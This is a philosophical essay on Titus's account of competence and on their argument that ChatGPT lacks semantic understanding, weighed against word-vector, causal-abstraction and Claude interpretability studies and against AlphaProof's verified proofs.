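P(the agent does A | the agent tries to do A) ≥ t

where the left side is the probability of success given an attempt, and t is a threshold. The probability is objective, which means that it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion or on a tally of past attempts. A fair coin has a probability of one half of landing heads if someone flips it, even if nobody ever does. The threshold varies with the activity: a batter who gets a hit three times in ten is very good, and a pilot who lands safely three times in ten is not. Titus allows that it may also vary with context or have no exact value.

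In earlier work, Titus described a competent agent's failures as cases in which the internal process is the same as in a success but something in the body or surroundings is different, as when a gust of wind blows a well-aimed arrow off course. By 2019 they thought that this description might fit the cases without always explaining what fundamentally goes wrong.

Titus turned to *Lyapunov functions* to model success and failure without deciding in advance which internal events distinguish them. Engineers use these functions to prove that a system is stable. A Lyapunov function L assigns a number to each state of a system. The number is zero at the goal and positive at every other nearby state, and it never increases as the system runs.

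Here is a toy example. Let x be a robot's distance in metres from its charger, and suppose that the robot always moves so that

x' = −x

where x' is the rate at which x changes per second. The further away the robot is, the faster it approaches. Take L = x². By the chain rule,

L' = 2x · x' = −2x²

which is never positive, so the robot never moves away from the charger. A robot that starts 3 metres away has L = 9. After one second it is about 1.1 metres away, and L has fallen to about 1.2. Because L' is negative everywhere except at the charger, the robot also keeps getting closer. A function that merely never increases would not guarantee this. The energy of a frictionless pendulum never increases, and the pendulum swings for ever.

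The mathematics requires a quantity that varies smoothly, as distance to a charger does. It is much less clear what that quantity would be when someone is trying to recall who sat next to them at a wedding. Titus acknowledges that goals other than positions in space and time would require considerable idealisation, but thinks researchers would learn something even from finding that no such model works.

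The equation for the robot also describes a cooling cup of coffee, if x is the difference between the coffee's temperature and the room's and we choose a suitable unit of time. The coffee reliably reaches room temperature, but it isn't trying to. So a Lyapunov function can describe an agent's reliability, but something else has to explain the trying. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, require a goal-directed agent to start an action in relation to a goal, to compensate or change strategy when something interferes, and to stop in a way that makes sense, for instance because it registers that it has succeeded. A well-designed robot might do all of this, though coffee does none of it.

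Titus asks for more than that. In *Competent Perspectives and the New Evil Demon Problem* (2015), a paper about knowledge, they argue that when an agent exercises a competence, the aim belongs to the agent's own perspective. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but no perspective from which it aims to do so. A good reasoner is drawn to an inference because it is a way of coming to know something, even if they could not explain this. The 2019 paper applies a similar distinction to animals. A bird may sing on purpose without any idea that singing attracts mates, so singing is the bird's own aim even if attracting a mate is not.

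Other philosophers require less than Titus does. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) proposes that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and defines "tried" in a technical sense that evaluators can apply. Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, characterises intelligence by behaviour. Both approaches are easier to test than Titus's, but neither is meant to establish that a system has a point of view.

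Titus suspects that consciousness is often part of the activity too. Their example in the 2020 essay is a difficult yoga pose, a forearm balance in which the person is keenly aware of where their weight is. Titus says we have no evidence that anyone can perform such poses unconsciously, so we shouldn't assume that we can describe the behaviour fully while leaving consciousness out. But if a robot with no consciousness held the same balance, Titus could say that it had performed a different task that merely looked the same. If that answer is always available, no machine's performance could ever count as evidence that it was doing what the person does.

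### How could anyone tell that a mind had been generated?

The engineers could measure the energy the robot leg used, but we have no comparable way to measure remembering. Titus notes that we may sometimes simply observe that a person's behaviour is competent, without calculating any probabilities. That is plausible for people because we already know they have aims, but whether a machine has aims is what we are trying to establish.

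Researchers could first study people and other animals to find which features of brain, body and surroundings affect a group of abilities: recalling an event after a single exposure, telling it apart from something imagined, and using it later for a purpose that nobody foresaw at the time. They could then build those features into a robot and remove them one by one. If the robot gained the abilities together, and lost them in the same combinations as people with brain damage do, that would be better evidence of remembering than a high score on a memory test. It would also be evidence against accounts that predicted a different pattern.

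But a computationalist would expect the same results, and so would someone who thought the robot only behaved as if it remembered. Titus proposes starting with simple robots and developing them to act more and more "as if they have minds of their own", but gives no test for when we can conclude that they do have minds. The comparison with animals can make that conclusion more reasonable, but mainly for machines whose bodies and ways of learning resemble an animal's.

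## ChatGPT: whether fluent text shows understanding

A chatbot has no body and learns mostly from text, so comparing it with animals does little to settle whether it has a mind. The main evidence that it does is its fluent, relevant writing. In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (2024, online 2023), Titus thinks fluent writing does not show that a system understands the words it takes in and produces, because the writing has a simpler explanation.

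Titus's argument starts from the *Functioning Criterion*, which any system with understanding must meet. It requires that the contents of a system's states help causally explain why the system works and behaves as it does. For example, when someone reads that a bridge is closed and takes another road, the content of the notice helps explain the detour. Meeting the criterion may not be enough for understanding, and Titus takes no position on whether understanding also requires consciousness or a body.

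To apply the criterion to language models, we have to compare explanations of their text that appeal to meaning with explanations that appeal to word placement. Titus classes ChatGPT, its predecessor GPT-3, and image generators such as DALL-E as *statistics-of-occurrence models*. Engineers either design these models to represent how often words or images occur together, or optimise them to predict text from data about word placement. Titus's *Statistical Hypothesis* is that they produce meaningful-looking text by tracking patterns of word placement, not meaning. People use words systematically to say things, so where a word appears correlates closely with what it means, and a model that tracked only placement would still write as though it tracked meaning.

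We can normally credit other people with understanding without this sort of inquiry because, as Titus points out, we know our own case from the inside and other people are built like us. Animals share some of that biology and evolutionary history, but with a chatbot we have only its side of a conversation to go on. People are also quick to see minds where there are none. In the 1960s, many reacted strongly to ELIZA, a simple program that hardly anyone would now credit with understanding. To avoid prejudging the matter, Titus uses an asterisk to mark engineers' technical uses of words like "knowledge" and "attention".

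### Linda the bank teller

Word2Vec, one of the older models in Titus's group, gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that fixes its position in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Training adjusts the numbers to help predict which words appear near one another, so words with similar surroundings end up close together. The vectors can then complete analogies by arithmetic. Researchers calculate

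vec(Cambodia) − vec(Switzerland) + vec(Swiss)

and look for the nearest word, which should be "Cambodian". One version of Word2Vec got 55 percent of a set of analogies about meaning right.

Titus accepts that these vectors carry information about nationality, because relations among the vectors correlate with relations among countries and peoples. But the model could carry that information without using it. The typical positions of "Switzerland" and "Swiss" in text differ in much the same way as those of "Cambodia" and "Cambodian", and that similarity is enough to produce the right answer.

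Titus tests this reasoning on a more impressive result involving a famous mistake. In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined antinuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent of the students chose it.

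Bhatia (2017), in *Associative Judgment and Vector Space Semantics*, got the same answer from Word2Vec and two other word-vector models. He averaged the vectors of the words in Linda's description to get a single vector q, did the same for each possible answer to get a vector r, and measured how closely the two pointed in the same direction:

similarity = (q · r) / (|q| |r|)

The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a toy example with invented two-dimensional vectors, Linda's description is (1, 0), "feminist" is (0.8, 0.6), and "bank" and "teller" are both (0, 1). Then "feminist" has a similarity of 0.8 to the description and "bank teller" has a similarity of 0. The average for "feminist bank teller" is about (0.27, 0.87), which has a similarity of about 0.29. Adding a word that suits Linda moves the average closer to her description, and the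 procedure doesn't account for the fact that the longer phrase describes fewer people.

All three models ranked "feminist" first, "feminist bank teller" second and "bank teller" last. This matches people's mistake of ranking "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", as well as their correct judgement in not ranking it above "feminist". Bhatia also had online participants supply the material for 82 similar problems. The similarity scores accounted for about 55 percent of the variation in people's answers to these, but for one older set of data the best of the three models accounted for only 14 percent.

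Titus treats this as the most developed behavioural case that such a model understands, but replies that word co-occurrence explains all of it. Words like "outspoken" and "justice" appear in similar contexts to "feminist" more often than to "teller", and the model can pick up this pattern without understanding what a feminist is. Bhatia would accept much of this, since he also traces the result to co-occurrence and aimed to predict the quick associations behind human judgement. They mainly disagree about how much of human judgement works the same way.

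People can also correct the mistake. When Tversky and Kahneman gave a version of the problem to 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36 percent got it wrong. Physicians who had made the same error about patients' symptoms seemed surprised and dismayed when they learned of it. Averaging word vectors can't lead to that discovery, and Bhatia attributes such reasoning to a second, more deliberate process. A current chatbot can explain the mistake, but explanations of the Linda problem are all over the internet, so the chatbot's explanation is weak evidence against the Statistical Hypothesis.

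GPT-3 predicts each next word from the text before it, and it can write summaries, which seems to require knowing what a text is about. Titus suggests that GPT-3 could rely on cues such as repeated terms, first sentences of paragraphs and phrases like "I will argue that", or on similar texts in its training data. When Titus asked ChatGPT to summarise a draft of the paper, it referred to "Statistical Outcome Models", a term the draft never used. Errors like that were common in 2023, but Titus's argument doesn't depend on them. It is meant to apply to better models too, as long as word placement still adequately explains what those models do.

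### Is tracking words a way of tracking meaning?

Someone might accept all this and still deny that it counts against understanding. Linguists have long observed that words appearing in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. If a word's meaning is just its pattern of use, then a model that tracks the pattern tracks the meaning.

Titus replies that a representation of dogs plausibly has to stand in some relation to dogs, and no amount of text guarantees that relation. Titus gives more attention to a milder version of the proposal, in which meaning depends only partly on word statistics. Judging that Linda is a typical feminist means attributing a property to her, which requires some sensitivity to what would make a person a feminist. Someone can notice that the words "table" and "chair" go together without recognising tables and chairs, but they need to recognise them to notice that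 the objects go together. If understanding were only a matter of tracking words, people would be wrong to think that they respond to the things they talk about. Titus adds that the proposal makes machine understanding easier to achieve by making it less interesting.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that human understanding consists only of tracking words. It is less effective against the view that tracking words is enough for one kind of understanding, because people could have that kind and other kinds too.

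Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes inferential semantics, which concerns relations between expressions (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), from referential semantics, which concerns the relation between words and the world. He lists Titus among those who hold that language models have syntax but no semantics, but suspects they mean only that the models lack referential semantics. He finds it odd to deny that the models have inferential semantics. They are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they have to guess what comes next, and he thinks good guessing requires semantics.

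The charitable reading doesn't quite fit, because Titus's criterion is whether semantic relations *among a system's states* explain what it does. This covers inference as well as reference, and Titus denies that we have reason to think language models meet it. The point about memory doesn't refute Titus either, because a model can generalise from word patterns without memorising sentences. Søgaard's evidence about reference is more of a challenge. The vectors for different languages have such similar layouts that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by lining them up, without starting from any translations. The layouts also correspond to those of image models. Søgaard takes this as support for "weak" reference, which is reference to some representation of the world rather than to the world itself. Titus could answer that people everywhere write about similar things, so their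 words would fall into similar patterns anyway.

### Intervening on a network

For Titus, the most interesting reply is that a model might learn to track meaning *because* doing so helps it predict text. Behaviour alone can't settle this, but experiments on the network might. Titus discusses a method called causal abstraction analysis, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate with a network that adds three numbers:

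1. Propose a causal model. Perhaps the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to the result.
2. Locate the model's variables in the network. Perhaps a certain group of units holds the sum of the first two numbers.
3. Intervene on them. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record the activity of those units, then run it on 1, 2 and 3 and paste the recorded activity in. If the proposal is right, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

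If every such swap has the predicted effect, the network uses the units as the sum, so they do more than correlate with it.

The researchers then applied the method to BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They *fine-tuned* it, or trained it further, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were tricky, such as "every baker eats no bread". The fine-tuned BERT got 88 percent of new examples right, compared with 46 percent for a network of an older design. Geiger and colleagues proposed that BERT works out how matching phrases in the two sentences are related, then combines the results. At each place they tested in the network, they tried a million swaps among 1,000 examples. For nearly every step in the proposed reasoning, they found a sizeable subset of examples on which all the swaps had the predicted effect.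 The subsets were much smaller for the older network.

The study also supports Titus's distinction between carrying information and using it. A standard correlational test found information about how the object phrases were related almost everywhere the researchers looked, but the swaps showed that BERT used it in only a few places.

Titus calls the method promising but has two reservations about this result. A causal model based on word co-occurrence might predict the effects of the swaps just as well, and the researchers didn't rule one out. Titus also objects that BERT had been fine-tuned to detect exactly the structure that the researchers then found, so the study doesn't show that predicting text produces such structure by itself. (They describe the training data as hand-labelled, whereas a program labelled it, but the objection is the same.)

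The study's comparisons partly support the objection about fine-tuning. Geiger and colleagues report that their baselines, which included BERT without fine-tuning, failed to realise the structure, though a model never trained to give the three labels could hardly do well. But the older network also failed, and it had the same task training without first being trained to predict text. So task training was not sufficient by itself, and either BERT's design or its training in predicting text must have contributed.

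### From Dallas to Sacramento

When Titus wrote the paper, they knew of no such analysis of GPT-3 or ChatGPT. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic have since run similar experiments on a commercial chatbot model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they asked it to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first identifies the state as Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention, or has just learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

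They first built a more readable stand-in for part of the model out of 30 million *features*, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Tracing the connections between active features suggested that "Dallas" activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the "Dallas" features in Claude itself, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Some direct association between Dallas and Austin operated alongside the two-step route. *ADAG* (2026) cites an analysis that found very similar circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, a model whose internals anyone can inspect.

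In another experiment, the model was told that a pregnant woman had abdominal pain, headache and nausea, and had to choose which other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the model's features for pre-eclampsia, it switched to decreased appetite, which fits its second-choice diagnosis. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses this as evidence that the model took an "understanding-like" route to its answer rather than a superficial one.

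These results largely answer the worry about fine-tuning for a specific structure, since nobody trained Claude to identify a state before naming its capital. They don't isolate the effect of predicting text, because Claude had other training too. It is less clear whether they rule out an explanation in terms of word placement. The "Texas" features might track the sort of text in which "Texas" is likely to appear. If so, replacing them with features that track text typical of California would also make "Sacramento" more likely.

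This reply can save the Statistical Hypothesis only by making it vaguer. If "patterns of word placement" means any regularity that a network could extract from text, the hypothesis fits whatever researchers find inside a language model and is no longer an alternative to an explanation in terms of meaning. If it means only which words tend to appear in which contexts, the hypothesis does not by itself predict an intermediate step that corresponds to the state a city is in. Titus prefers the hypothesis because it is simpler, and it does appeal to fewer kinds of property. But the simplest way to predict the outcome of the next swap is to consult a map. By Titus's fairly weak standard, that is a reason to say that content helps explain this behaviour.

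Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They suspect similar mechanisms operate in other cases, but say they can't guarantee it. The successful cases can't establish that the model meets Titus's criterion, which requires semantic relations to *typically* drive a system's behaviour.

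### Training on right answers

Besides training ChatGPT to predict text, OpenAI had people rank its possible replies and used *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, to make highly ranked replies more likely. OpenAI told the raters for InstructGPT, an earlier model trained in a similar way, to prefer truthful answers, and the model's score on a test of truthfulness roughly doubled. Titus points out that nearly all of the gain came from replies like "I have no comment" in place of wrong answers. OpenAI also acknowledged that ChatGPT's reinforcement learning had "no source of truth". Titus concludes that this training probably didn't make ChatGPT sensitive to meaning.

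AI companies now also reward models for solving mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. These models are still trained first to predict text, but they are no longer optimised for that alone, so they fit Titus's definition less well. In these subjects, the training does have a source of truth, but it may still not reward understanding. A proof checker tests whether each step obeys formal rules, regardless of what the symbols mean, so Titus could say that the training again rewards something that only correlates with meaning.

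The results are still hard to explain by word placement. As early as 2024, AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that combines a language model with reinforcement learning, solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote its proofs in the language of Lean, a program that checks every step, so text that only resembled a proof would not have passed. The problems were new, so the system could not have adapted a published solution in the way GPT-3 might have adapted an existing summary.

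This is stronger evidence against the Statistical Hypothesis than it is for the idea that the models understand. Lean follows the rules of proof too, and nobody thinks it understands algebra. A system that finds a long new proof must be sensitive to what follows from what, and to which of the many permitted steps are worth taking. That is good evidence of something close to Søgaard's inferential semantics, but little evidence about whether the system's words refer to anything.

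Titus doubts that training on images would help much with reference, because pictures share few properties with the objects they show. A picture of a dollar bill can have square corners like the bill itself, but a bill photographed at an angle doesn't look rectangular, and no image has the property of being a cat. Even if an image generator did track square corners in pictures, it would do so whether or not the real object had them, so the object's own shape would make no difference to how the system worked. This is less clear for a robot that uses a camera to see the objects it is handling, because it could learn from the consequences of its mistakes.

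### A weaker standard than Titus's own

Titus acknowledges not having shown that these models definitely lack understanding, but recommends concluding that current and near-future models do lack it unless new evidence turns up. They want researchers to look for such evidence with methods like causal abstraction, and warn that crediting chatbots with understanding too early could lead people to trust them too much.

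Like Titus's generative view, the argument requires an account of how a mechanism produces a mental capacity, and impressive behaviour is no substitute. But in the ChatGPT paper Titus allows that a system could meet the Functioning Criterion even if only formal properties ultimately drive it, provided its states have contents and change in ways that respect those contents. Computationalists such as Fodor explain minds this way. Titus says in a note that they favour a more demanding standard but adopt this one because it is weaker and widely accepted.

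So someone who thinks that remembering is a computation, and rejects the generative view altogether, can still accept the case against ChatGPT. Relying on the weaker standard also makes that case easier to overturn. A model that fails the weaker standard fails Titus's preferred one too, but experiments like the one with Dallas and Sacramento could eventually show that a model meets the weaker standard across most of what it does. To keep denying that the model understands, Titus would then have to defend the stronger standard, which the ChatGPT paper does not do.
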